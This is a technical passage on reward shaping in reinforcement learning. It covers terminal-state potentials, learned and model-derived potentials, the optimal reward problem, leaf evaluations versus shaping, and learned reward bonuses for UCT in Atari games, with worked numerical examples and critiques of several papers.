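The proof above assumes an endless path, but most training episodes stop when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time. The term γ^N Φ(s_N) then remains in the return. Grześ (2017) observed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change the best policy because it depends on where the episode ends, and so on what the agent did.

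In the paper's example, an agent starts in a state with potential 0 and chooses between two final states. One brings no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the other brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

A fall can score higher than staying upright in the same way. In the balancing task, the reward is again −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. A bicycle is easier to balance when it is moving, so a designer might set the potential equal to its speed in metres per second. If the bicycle is travelling at a steady 3 metres per second, the formula still gives a potential of 3 at the moment it falls.

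| What the agent does | Return without shaping | With a potential of 3 at the fall | With a potential of 0 at the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides on for ever | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Falls at the next step | −1 | −1.03 | −4 |

Each step at a steady speed brings a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, and over an unlimited future these losses add up to −3. If the potential stays at 3 after a fall, an agent that falls loses 0.03 once, receives the penalty of 1, and loses nothing more because the episode is over. The best policy is therefore to fall immediately.

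Searching further ahead makes this mistake worse. A search without a leaf evaluation would keep riding if it looked at most 41 steps ahead, because the losses from riding would not yet exceed 1.03. If it looked 42 or more steps ahead, it would choose to fall.

Grześ's remedy sets the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. The fall then has a total reward of −4 and riding on has −3, the same difference of 1 as in the original task. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead. In the bicycle example, that would leave the fall at −1 and riding at −3, so the agent would still fall.

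Negative potentials distort the comparison in the other direction. If the potential were −3 throughout, riding on would return 3 and falling would return −0.97, a gap of almost 4 compared with 1 in the original task. An agent weighing a small risk of falling against some other reward might then be too cautious.

The remedy applies only where the task really ends. A tree search also stops its simulated paths at the depth limit, and Grześ notes that shaping in planning requires a nonzero potential at that limit. If the potential were zero there, the shaping rewards on every path would add up to −Φ(s₀), and the search would make the same choice as it would without shaping.

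### Potentials from rough estimates and from learning

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return from each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that with this potential, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero. The best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative expected shaped reward, so an agent could choose correctly by comparing immediate rewards. A designer who knew this function would have little need for a learning agent, so practical potentials approximate it.

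Ng and colleagues designed their potential functions by hand. In one test task, the agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent would make about 0.8 steps of progress per move, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. On a 10 by 10 grid, the starting corner has a potential of −22.5. In another task, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had.

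Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, proposed a method for tasks where nobody can write down such an estimate. The agent divides the range of each measurement, such as position or speed, into small intervals and learns its policy on this fine grid. At the same time, it learns a value function on a coarser grid and uses those values as the potential for the fine grid. The coarse grid has fewer states, so the agent needs less experience to learn which of them lead to a reward. The potential changes as the agent learns, but later work proved that this also leaves the best policy unchanged.

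Grześ and Kudenko also argue that shaping has a practical advantage over starting values when a neural network stores the estimates. Setting a network's starting values is difficult, and training would quickly change them, whereas shaping rewards continue throughout training.

Their second method learns a potential for R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the task, plans with it, and treats unfamiliar actions as leading to very good states. The potential comes from a model in which every move is possible until experience shows otherwise. This model is deliberately optimistic because R-max is still guaranteed to learn efficiently if the potential never underestimates a state's true value. A potential that exaggerates a danger could invalidate that guarantee.

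A potential that an agent learns from its own experience can't warn it about the first disaster. The coarse grid contains no information about falls until the agent has fallen, though it may then reduce the number of falls the agent needs to learn which states come before one.

### Potentials from language and vision models

A model trained on other data can supply a potential before the agent has reached the outcome itself. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Their method works as follows:

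1. The agent explores for a while and stores images of what happened.
2. The vision-language model receives pairs of these images with a description of the goal, and picks the image that is closer to it.
3. A second, smaller network learns to give each image a score that fits these choices.
4. The program squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses them as the potential, with zero in terminal states.
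5. The agent continues to learn with the shaping rewards, and the cycle repeats with new images.

The limit of 0.9 matters because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. On the final step into the goal, shaping subtracts the potential of the previous state, which leaves at least 0.1 of the reward.

The experiments used seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave. The vision-language models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and often wrong. They picked the right image in 48% to 75% of the pairs in which they stated a preference, while always picking the image in the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time. In the four tasks that used the larger model, it picked the second image in at least 80% of its choices.

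Even so, agents learned faster on average with the potential than with the original reward alone. The improvement was slight for opening a drawer and opening a door, where the choices were no better than chance. For pressing a button, where 59% of the choices were right, agents also learned faster than with a detailed hand-designed reward.

Müller and Kudenko compared the potential-based method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the reward. RL-VLM-F matched the potential-based method in two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. These averages come from only five runs per task, but they fit the theorem, since adding wrong scores directly to the reward can change the best policy.

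Another test on the door task, with 20 runs per setting, used computed labels of known accuracy. Learning became clearly faster once at least 60% of the labels were right. When every label was wrong, agents tended to do worse at first than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential may have made the agents explore more. The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent learns, so this result can't be predicted from it.

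Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a potential based on text. A language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current subgoal from 0 to 1. They apply the theorem to these scores and conclude that errors in them can slow learning but can't change the best policy. They check this numerically with three states and four potentials, one with values up to 20 times the task's reward, and the best policy stays the same each time.

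However, the check does not meet the terminal condition. In this small task, with γ = 0.9, the best policy reaches the end in two steps and returns 0.9. For a potential of 1 in every state, the paper gives a shaped return of 0.71. The theorem would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the difference of 0.81 is the term γ^2 Φ(s₂) left over from the final state. This term does not change the best policy with the potentials used in the check, but it would if the final state had a potential of −2. Before subtracting Φ(s₀), which is the same for both policies, finishing would then return −0.72, while moving back and forth between the first two states would return −0.47.

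The paper's formula has a similar gap when the subgoal changes. Both terms of the shaping reward use the old subgoal, so an agent that completes it gains credit for a score near 1. The next step subtracts only the score for the new subgoal, which may be near 0, so the terms don't cancel and the agent keeps most of the credit. If a revised plan later included the same subgoal, the agent could undo its work and earn the credit again, much as the bicycle earned its reward on every lap. Using the new subgoal's score in the first term whenever the subgoal changes would restore the cancellation.

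Hounwanou and colleagues also ran a small learning experiment in a grid world with a key and a locked door. They ran it without shaping because scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether these potentials speed up learning.

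## A foraging bird and a marble maze, or when the agent's reward should differ from the designer's

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best over the whole future. An agent that searches only a few steps ahead may never find that policy, so this guarantee may not help it much. It might do better with a reward that would lead a perfect planner to a worse policy.

Singh, Lewis and Barto framed the choice of the agent's reward as an optimisation problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They were thinking of evolution, with reproductive success as the objective reward and an animal's built-in likes and dislikes as the internal one. Sorg's University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), restated the problem for people who build agents.

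### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

The designer starts with an environment M, an objective reward, and an agent G whose search depth and learning method are already fixed. Only the agent's internal reward R is open, and the designer picks it from some set of candidates. To test a candidate, the designer lets the agent plan with it in M, records the resulting history h, and computes the objective return U(h). The optimal reward is

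R* = the R in the set that maximises E[ U(h) ], where h comes from agent G planning with R in M

The internal reward affects the agent's behaviour but isn't counted in the score. If the set includes the objective reward, R* does at least as well, because the designer can always choose the objective reward.

The best internal reward, R*, depends on the agent as well as the task, and it can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg demonstrates this with a learner that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm across a grid to catch a fish worth 1. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit from it, so R* strongly rewards worms and heavily penalises fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, R* penalises worms and rewards fish.

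An agent's reward often differs from its designer's unintentionally, because the designer's preferences are hard to specify. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates those preferences. The optimal reward problem instead assumes that the designer can state the objective exactly and measure every candidate reward against it, so any difference between the two rewards is deliberate.

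### A bird that cannot plan as far as the worm

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the idea on a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors that connect only at the left. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird always knows where the worm is. It learns a model of the grid from experience, searches every possibility to a fixed depth, and breaks ties between actions at random.

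The objective reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The bird needs six moves to get from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one and a seventh action to eat, and the reward arrives one step later, when the bird is full. A search therefore needs a depth of 8 to find the reward from anywhere in the grid. With a shallower search, the bird is sometimes too far away to find any reward, so the search values all its actions at zero and the bird wanders.

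The researchers added a bonus proportional to

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it took on the previous step earns nothing, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9 times the bonus's weight. This rewards the bird for exploring systematically, which sooner or later brings the worm within its search depth.

For each depth from 0 to 9, the researchers looked for the best weights for the worm and the bonus, then compared the resulting reward with the plain reward over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward could help. At depths 8 and 9 the plain reward was already optimal. The bonus helped at depths 1 to 7, especially in the middle of that range. In some cases it helped at least as much as searching two steps deeper.

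The delayed outcome here was a meal rather than a disaster. A leaf evaluation could also have solved the problem, since correct values at the leaves would have led the bird straight to the worm at any search depth of 1 or more. The advantage of the bonus is that the designer doesn't need to know which places are valuable.

Changing the reward can also help where deeper planning would not. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a version in which the bird sees the worm only when they are in the same place. This bird plans with no depth limit, but its model treats what the bird currently sees as the full state of the world. The model therefore keeps predicting food where the bird has found food before, and the bird gets stuck. In 10,000 steps, the bird ate about 1 worm with the plain reward, 61 when it acted at random, and 409 with the best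 combination of worm reward and bonus.

Sorg and colleagues ran the same test for longer. With the bonus, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, about 65% as many as an agent that kept track of where the worm could still be.

Another of their experiments is closer to avoiding a trap. Two squares in the middle of the grid were dark, and the bird couldn't tell them apart. With the plain reward, it kept entering them and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The researchers added a penalty for moves the model had predicted badly and a small bonus for actions the bird had seldom tried. The bird then took the long way round, and its intake rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step. Rounded versions of the same weights also worked well in a second grid, where a fan blew the bird away from the food.

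### Leaf values are a kind of shaping

These experiments compared a changed reward with the plain one. Most designers of search programs would have tried a leaf evaluation first. Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared changed rewards with leaf evaluations in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011). They first prove, as a lemma, that a leaf evaluation L has the same effect as potential-based shaping with L as the potential.

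The proof uses the same cancellation as the shaping theorem. Over a search of H steps from state s₀, the shaping rewards add up to γ^H L(s_H) − L(s₀). The first term is what the leaf evaluation would add, so the shaped return equals the leaf-evaluation return minus L(s₀). Every path starts in s₀, so subtracting L(s₀) doesn't change how the paths rank.

Sorg and colleagues note that a constant difference leaves the chosen action unchanged in the searches they studied, though it doesn't guarantee this for every approximate search. In UCT, for example, shaping lowers the estimates of all the actions in a state s by the same L(s), so the selection rule picks the same action as it would without shaping. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had earlier adapted shaping to agents that learn a model and plan with it, in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2008).

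The coin example illustrates the lemma. Without a leaf evaluation, the search had to count 33 steps to leave the coin (action B) instead of taking it and dying at step 20 (action A). Suppose it now counts only one step, but L gives the correct value of every state. That value is 10 before the choice and after B, and about 1.74 after A, when 19 payments remain.

| Action | First reward | Discounted value of the next state | Total with leaf evaluation | Shaped reward for the step |
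|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, take the coin | 1.100 | 1.721 | 2.821 | −7.179 |
| B, leave the coin | 0.100 | 9.900 | 10.000 | 0.000 |

Either way, B leads by about 7.2, the difference over the whole future. The values don't have to be exact. If L's value for the state after A is correct, the search chooses B as long as L's value for the state after B is above 2.75, just over a quarter of the true value.

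So a learned value function and a potential-based reward give a short search the same information. Any advantage of changing the reward must come from rewards that aren't potential-based.

### Two paths to the same place

Such rewards can express preferences that no leaf evaluation can. The proof uses just two paths, which both start in state s₁ and end in state s₃ two steps later, one through s₂ and the other through s₄. The agent takes the same actions on both paths, and neither earns any objective reward.

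With a leaf evaluation, both paths have the return γ^2 L(s₃), whatever L is. With the equivalent shaping, both have γ^2 L(s₃) − L(s₁). A general reward can give the agent −1 for entering s₄, so that the first path has a return of 0 and the second a return of −1. General rewards can therefore do everything leaf evaluations can, and can also distinguish these two paths, so a designer who can choose any reward gains nothing by also optimising a leaf evaluation.

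This extra freedom can help when the search makes errors between the root and the leaf. If the search computed everything there exactly, a designer would have no reason to make the agent prefer one of the two equally good paths. But suppose that s₄ lies next to a pit, and that the search samples too few of the slips that would send the agent into it. The search then overrates paths through s₄, and a penalty for entering that state can correct the error where it arises.

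### Three sources of error

Sorg and colleagues separate the errors by comparing three kinds of search.

| Search | Cut-off depth | Sampling error | Poor early trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search to depth H | Yes | No | No |
| Sparse Sampling | Yes | Yes | No |
| UCT | Yes | Yes, if outcomes are random | Yes |

A full search considers every action and every possible outcome with its correct probability, so it goes wrong only because it stops at depth H. Using the optimal value function at the leaves corrects that completely, so no reward can do better.

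Sparse Sampling, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, tries every action but draws only C random outcomes for each. The resulting estimates are noisy, and they are also too high on average because the search takes the highest of several noisy estimates at every level. Suppose each of four actions leads to a value of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so all are worth 0.5. With two samples per action, the highest of the four averages has an expected value of 0.84. The search passes that inflated estimate up to the next level, where taking the maximum inflates it again.

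UCT also averages in its early trajectories, which include many bad actions the agent would never take in practice. In chess, this averaging hid forced losses among harmless replies. In a maze, it can hide a safe route, because a square on that route gets a low average if most early trajectories through it end in pits.

A leaf evaluation enters the calculation only at the end of a path, so even a perfect one doesn't prevent errors from building up between the leaf and the root. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) analyses a tree search with a learned model and divides the planning error into model bias, leaf-evaluation bias and random deviation, with leaf errors shrinking by γ^H. It defines leaf-evaluation bias as the whole gap between the return the model predicts and the search's average estimate. In a search that averages as UCT does,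 poor early trajectories add to this gap even when the leaf values are perfect.

### The marble maze

To measure how much this matters, Sorg and colleagues used mazes of 5 × 5 squares with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Each run used a maze drawn at random from the solvable ones. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. Falling into a pit also returns it to the start, but without a penalty. As in the coin example, the agent loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned.

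The agents learned how the maze responded to their moves by counting outcomes. The researchers compared four ways of helping the search:

- a general reward, with a separate adjustable number for every combination of square, move and next square
- a leaf evaluation with one adjustable number per square, trained by the same method as the general reward
- a leaf evaluation learned by SARSA, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour
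- the exact optimal values

For the first two, they extended the gradient method from their earlier paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. The method adjusts the numbers in whatever direction increases the objective reward.

In the Sparse Sampling test, each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent sideways. The search sampled two outcomes per action and looked between one and four moves ahead. The goal is at least eight moves from the start, so with the plain reward none of these searches could find it from there. Learned rewards beat both kinds of learned leaf values at every depth and came close to optimal behaviour.

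With the exact optimal values, the agent did better searching to depth 1 than to depth 3. Greater depth had helped with the plain reward because the search could reach the goal from more squares. But perfect values at the leaves already account for everything further ahead, so the extra levels only added noise and more inflated maxima between the leaves and the root.

The UCT test removed the random slips, so sampling of chance outcomes could not explain the result. Each decision used 100 trajectories, with depths from 1 to 15. The exact values again helped less in a deep tree (depth 15) than in a shallow one (depth 5). With four moves per square, there are 1,024 sequences of five moves and more than a billion of fifteen, so 100 trajectories cover little of the deeper tree. The average return of a good first move also includes a lot of aimless wandering afterwards. Learned rewards again came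 close to optimal at every depth tested.

A reward can correct these errors because it acts near the root. If a move leads towards a pit, a penalty on that move lowers the return of every trajectory that begins with it. The value of a leaf state affects only the trajectories that end there, and after fifteen steps a trajectory may end almost anywhere.

Experiments with UCT also gave evidence that the true values are not always the best leaf values for a limited search. At depth 5, leaf values trained by the gradient method beat the exact optimal values. The training had adjusted them to the search's mistakes.

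With Sparse Sampling, however, the leaf values trained by the gradient method did worse than those learned by SARSA. Both sets have one number per square, so the best possible set would do at least as well as SARSA's, and the gradient method evidently didn't find it. Part of the gap between rewards and leaf values may therefore come from poor training of the leaf values.

### When the reward contains the answer

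The mazes have only 25 squares, and the general reward had far more adjustable numbers than the leaf evaluation. Each square has four moves, and each move can lead to at most three squares, so up to 300 of the general reward's numbers could affect the search, compared with 25 for the leaf evaluation.

A table of that size can store the solution. Sorg's dissertation describes a reward of 0 for the action the designer wants in each state and −1 for any other. A full search then follows the designer's policy at any depth of 1 or more, even if its model of the world is wrong. The search adds nothing, because the reward already specifies which action to take. Near-optimal play at every depth is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and it doesn't show that a learned reward would work in squares the agent has never visited.

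Sorg tried a fairer comparison in Othello, a board game with about 10^28 positions, too many for a table. Both approaches used the same 64 weights, one for each square, with a positive sign for the agent's pieces and a negative sign for the opponent's. In the potential-based version, the search added up changes in the weighted total, so only the final position mattered. In the general version, it added the whole total at every step, so the positions along the way mattered too. The agent searched with 100 UCT trajectories per move against an opponent that searched to the same depth with the plain reward.

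| Search depth | Learned rewards compared with leaf values |
|---|---|
| 2 | No advantage |
| 16 | Clearly better |
| 32 | No significant difference from the best leaf values |

At depth 2, the paths were too short for what happened in the middle to matter. Sorg suspects that 100 trajectories at depth 32 gave estimates too biased for either approach to correct. The advantage was real, but it appeared only at depth 16, one of the three depths. As with the foraging bird, the changed reward helped most when the search was neither too good nor too poor.

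Finding the reward also takes computation. The researchers chose the bird's weights by running the whole simulation again for each candidate, and the gradient method needed tens of thousands of steps in every maze. Sorg acknowledges that the dissertation leaves this computation out and recommends comparing it with the benefit of using the same amount on the search itself.

### Shaping inside AlphaZero

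AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, already uses a learned value to evaluate the end of each simulated line of play. Boeckx and Neyt (2026) asked whether shaping could still speed up its training in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*. They used Othello and built a potential Φ from seven standard heuristics, such as how many legal moves a player has and which corners they hold.

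When the search reaches a new leaf, their method replaces the network's value v with

v′ = v + λ[γΦ(leaf) − Φ(parent)]

where the parent is the position one move earlier and λ is 0.15. The expression in brackets looks like potential-based shaping, but the lemma requires the shaping rewards from every step between the root and the leaf. Boeckx and Neyt add only the last one, so the parent's potential doesn't cancel.

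Because the formula counts only the final rise in potential, it can rank two lines of play in the opposite order from full shaping. Suppose γ is 1, the potential at the root is 0, and all potentials are measured from one player's point of view. On the first line the potential rises to 0.5 and then to 0.6. On the second it rises to 0.1 and then to 0.4. Full shaping favours the first line, by 0.6 to 0.4, while the formula favours the second, by 0.3 to 0.1 before multiplying by λ.

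Adding up the shaping rewards from every step would not have made the method harmless either. By the lemma, this would have amounted to adding Φ to the leaf evaluation v, which already estimates the final result of the game. To leave the search's choices unchanged, the network would have to learn the values of the shaped task, which are lower by exactly Φ. But Boeckx and Neyt kept training it on the unshaped results.

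They counted how many rounds of training each version needed to win 75% of its games against Edax, a strong Othello program, at the highest level they used. All shaping was off during these test games. The version with shaping in the search alone was slightly slower than ordinary AlphaZero. The version that had no shaping in the search but trained the network to predict Φ as an additional task was slightly faster in only some settings. Only the version that did both was consistently faster than ordinary AlphaZero.

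Potentials have been more useful in some other searches. In *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim et al. (2015) built them into the search of agents that plan while still uncertain how their environment works. These agents learned significantly better on standard test problems. In AlphaZero, even the combined method's advantage shrank as simulations per move increased. Boeckx and Neyt think the program finds good strategies without guidance when it searches more.

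## Learned reward bonuses in twenty-five Atari games

In the marble maze, the learned reward was a table with a separate number for each possible move between squares. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels in up to 128 colours, which allows far too many possible screens for a table, so Guo and colleagues used a neural network to compute a reward bonus from the screen. What the agent learns in one situation can then affect its choices in similar ones. They trained a bonus for each of 25 games and compared how much it improved UCT with how much extra search did.

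### Less than two seconds of lookahead

UCT's model was the Atari 2600 emulator in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of about 50 test games. The emulator simulated the games exactly. For every decision, UCT sampled 100 trajectories of 100 frames each. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so each trajectory contained 25 decisions and covered about 1.7 seconds of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

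The search leaves most possibilities unexplored even over this short stretch. In Q*Bert, where the agent had five actions, it tried 100 of the roughly 3 × 10^17 possible sequences of 25 decisions.

The objective reward was the change in score, simplified to +1 for any gain and −1 for any loss. In games that deduct nothing for a lost life, a death affected the search only through the points missed in the rest of the 1.7-second lookahead.

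### Training a reward as if it were a policy

The training method extends policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which Sorg and colleagues introduced in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Because the planner uses a fixed procedure to turn a reward function into actions, the numbers in the reward function determine the agent's policy. Methods that train policies directly can therefore train these numbers too. Such methods let the agent choose partly at random, then make the choices that preceded a high return more likely.

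PGRD also has to calculate how a change in the reward would alter the agent's choices. This calculation resembles planning, because the effect on an action's value is the effect on its immediate reward plus the discounted effect on the rewards along the best continuation. With a search depth of zero, PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method.

Sorg and colleagues proved that the method converges under certain conditions, usually to a local optimum. They also tested it on the foraging bird with a false model that left out the walls between corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, and deeper search slowed it further. With a reward table that had an entry for every situation and action, the bird still eventually foraged as well as possible at every search depth they plotted.

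Guo and colleagues called their version PGRD-DL, for deep learning. It works as follows:

1. The network receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs a bonus for each action. The internal reward is this bonus plus the change in score.
2. UCT runs its 100 trajectories with the internal reward and calculates Q, the average discounted total for each action available now.
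3. During training, the agent picks an action at random with a probability proportional to e^Q. This rule, called softmax, favours high averages but sometimes tries other actions.
4. The program records the change in the actual score, without the bonus.
5. When the player loses a life, the program adjusts the network so that actions followed by a good score become more likely.

Nothing else in the planner changes during training. In the test games, the agent always takes the action with the highest average.

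The fifth step has to connect a change in the score to bonuses that the search added up much earlier. For each decision, the program calculates a gradient z, which describes how each weight in the network affects the log-probability of the action the agent took. It keeps a fading sum of these gradients, called a trace, and uses it to build up the total adjustment g:

trace ← 0.99 × trace + z

g ← g + (r − b) × trace

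Here r is the latest change in score and b is the running average of these changes. An action taken 25 decisions before the score changes still gets 78% as much credit as the latest action. Guo and colleagues added the baseline b because scores vary so much by chance that the original PGRD could make the network's weights diverge.

To calculate z, the program works back through UCT's averages. Take a simulated step h decisions below the root, in a trajectory that began with action x. Let p(x) be the probability of x and n(x) the number of trajectories that began with it. Raising the bonus at that step by a small amount changes the log-probability of the action the agent took by that amount multiplied by

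(1 − p(x)) γ^h / n(x) if the agent took x, or

−p(x) γ^h / n(x) if it took another action.

Suppose the agent moved left. That move had a probability of 0.3, and 20 trajectories began with it. Ten decisions down one of those trajectories, the factor is about 0.032. Moving right had a probability of 0.5, and 40 trajectories began with it. At the same depth in one of those, the factor is about −0.011. If the score then rises by more than the average, training raises the bonuses along the trajectories that began with left and lowers those along the others. If the score rises by less than the average, training does the reverse.

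This formula treats the 100 trajectories as fixed, so the gradient leaves out the bonus's effect on which trajectories UCT samples.

### Learning to leave the coin

In the coin example, a one-step search gives taking the coin (action A) a total of 1.1 and leaving it (action B) a total of 0.1. A bonus of −1.5 on A lowers its total to −0.4, so the search chooses B. Any penalty above 1 would lead to the same choice.

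PGRD can learn this penalty from complete lives. At the start, softmax picks A 73% of the time and B 27%, so the agent tries both. The long-run return is 2.82 for A and 10 for B. Without a baseline, the average gradient for the bonus on A is 0.73 × 0.27 × (2.82 − 10), or about −1.4, so training lowers that bonus. Once it falls below −1, an agent that takes the action with the highest total leaves the coin.

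The baseline can reverse the result. Suppose b is 0.1, the agent's regular reward. Every ordinary reward then counts as zero, whether the agent lives for 20 steps or forever. Action A totals 1, from the coin, and B totals 0, so the gradient becomes positive and training encourages A. Subtracting an average is harmless in a task that never ends, because the same number of steps follows every action, but when death ends the episode, the subtraction can cancel out the reward the agent loses by dying.

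Guo and colleagues' formulas have this weakness because training episodes end when a life is lost. It may matter less in Q*Bert. The score doesn't change during a fall, so each step of the fall contributes −b to the total for the hop that caused it. The search has difficulty reaching the end of a long fall, but the extra steps strengthen the training signal against the hop.

### An enemy ahead and an edge to the left

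Guo and colleagues illustrate what the network learned with one state from each of two games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while enemies give chase. In the example state, the player is moving up and will run into an enemy unless it changes direction. No action changes the score immediately, but the learned bonus is negative for continuing up and positive for the actions that lead away from the enemy.

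In the Q*Bert state, moving left could take the player off the pyramid. The bonus was negative for left and positive for the other actions. Guo and colleagues switched off planning during the fall because every action led to the same next state.

These penalties apply when the player chooses a move, while the outcome can still be avoided. As in the marble maze, a penalty on the first move lowers the total of every trajectory that begins with that move. The penalty therefore works even if the search stops before the fall ends, or if UCT's averages for a safe hop and a fatal one would otherwise be close.

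The bonuses also depend on the situation. In a plot of one game of Q*Bert, the action with the highest bonus changes many times, so the network learned more than a general preference for certain directions.

### Scores against deeper and wider search

For each Atari game, the researchers trained the bonus for up to 5,000 plays or a million steps, whichever came first. They then fixed the bonus and played the game 20 times to test it. Computing the bonuses raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the researchers also tested two versions of plain UCT with more time, one that searched 200 frames ahead and one that sampled 200 trajectories. Both took slightly longer per decision than UCT with the bonus.

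| Game | Plain UCT | UCT with learned bonus | Double depth | Double trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 | 4,967 |
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Road Runner | 8,520 | 32,795 | 12,950 | 7,217 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |
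| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 109,083 | 144,410 |

The bonus improved the mean score significantly in 18 of the 25 games, and raised it more than tenfold in four of them. In 15 of the 18, it also beat the better of the two larger searches. In Q*Bert, doubling the depth multiplied the score by 2.4, while the bonus multiplied it by 17.6.

The three exceptions were Asterix, Space Invaders and Robotank, where the bonus helped but doubling the depth helped more. The Asterix result is uncertain, because the mean with the bonus has a standard error of almost 20,000 points.

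The bonus did not significantly improve scores in the remaining seven games, and in Up'n Down the mean score fell by 19%. That drop is about twice its standard error, so it could be partly chance. Doubling the depth also lowered the score in that game.

The standard errors measure variation among the 20 test games. They don't show how much the result would change if the network were trained again from the start.

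### What the comparison leaves out

The extra search time in the comparison accounts for the time needed to use the bonus, but not the time needed to learn it. If each training step was one decision of 300 milliseconds, a million steps took about 83 hours of planning per game, while plain UCT needs no training. The training may still be worthwhile for an agent that will play the same game many times, but the results don't show that a bonus is a better use of computation overall.

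Guo and colleagues chose the learning rate by comparing four values on Ms. Pac-Man and Q*Bert, the same two games they use as illustrations, so the scores for these games may be somewhat inflated. That choice can't explain the improvements in the other games, which used the same learning rate.

A more important omission is a comparison with a learned leaf evaluation. Guo and colleagues observe that designers often don't know what value to put at the end of a search, but a network could have learned one from the same training games. A leaf evaluation is equivalent to a potential-based bonus, so the comparison would have tested whether being able to learn other kinds of bonuses mattered in Atari. MuZero later combined search with a learned value in these games.

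The evidence that the bonuses work by preventing delayed disasters is also thin. The researchers watched games and examined individual states, then published pictures of two of those states. They didn't count falls or captures with and without the bonus, or remove the penalties for dangerous moves to see how much of the improvement disappeared. A higher score could also come from bonuses that lead the player towards points. The two pictures show that the network had learned to discourage some dangerous moves, but the scores don't show how much this contributed to the improvement.

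The test games also used the same search depth and number of trajectories as training. The network had learned to correct the errors of that particular search, so the experiment does not show whether its bonus would help or hurt a larger search.

### A penalty for death without any training

A much simpler method, a fixed penalty for losing a life, might have provided some of the benefit. Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018) tried such a penalty in a different Atari planner in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*. Their planner repeatedly simulates a sequence of actions and stops when no feature on the screen is new or has been reached in fewer steps than before. This directs the search towards unfamiliar situations without any learning.

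The researchers noticed that the planner sometimes let the player die unnecessarily, because some games deduct little or nothing for a lost life. They subtracted 500,000 for each death and multiplied all negative rewards by 50,000. The scores below are averages of five games.

| Game | Time per decision | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 0.5 seconds | 3,375 | 15,970 |
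| Q*Bert | 32 seconds | 8,390 | 26,875 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 32 seconds | 19,667 | 23,033 |
| Road Runner | 0.5 seconds | 2,360 | 31,140 |
| Time Pilot | 0.5 seconds | 7,640 | 3,540 |

In Q*Bert, the search scored higher with half a second and the penalties than with 32 seconds and no penalties. The simulated steps must often have reached the deaths already, since a penalty at the moment of death can't affect a search that stops earlier. In Time Pilot, however, the penalties cut the score by more than half, perhaps because they were so large that they made the player too cautious.

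These scores aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues. Bandres and colleagues used another search method and chose an action only every 15 frames, so the same number of decisions covered almost four times as much play. UCT looked 100 frames ahead and may often have stopped before the end of a fall. Even so, testing UCT with the same simple penalty would have been informative. If the penalty had closed most of the gap in Q*Bert, the main problem would have been its absence, and the network's advantage would have been that it could apply one earlier.

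### From correcting a search to guiding a learner

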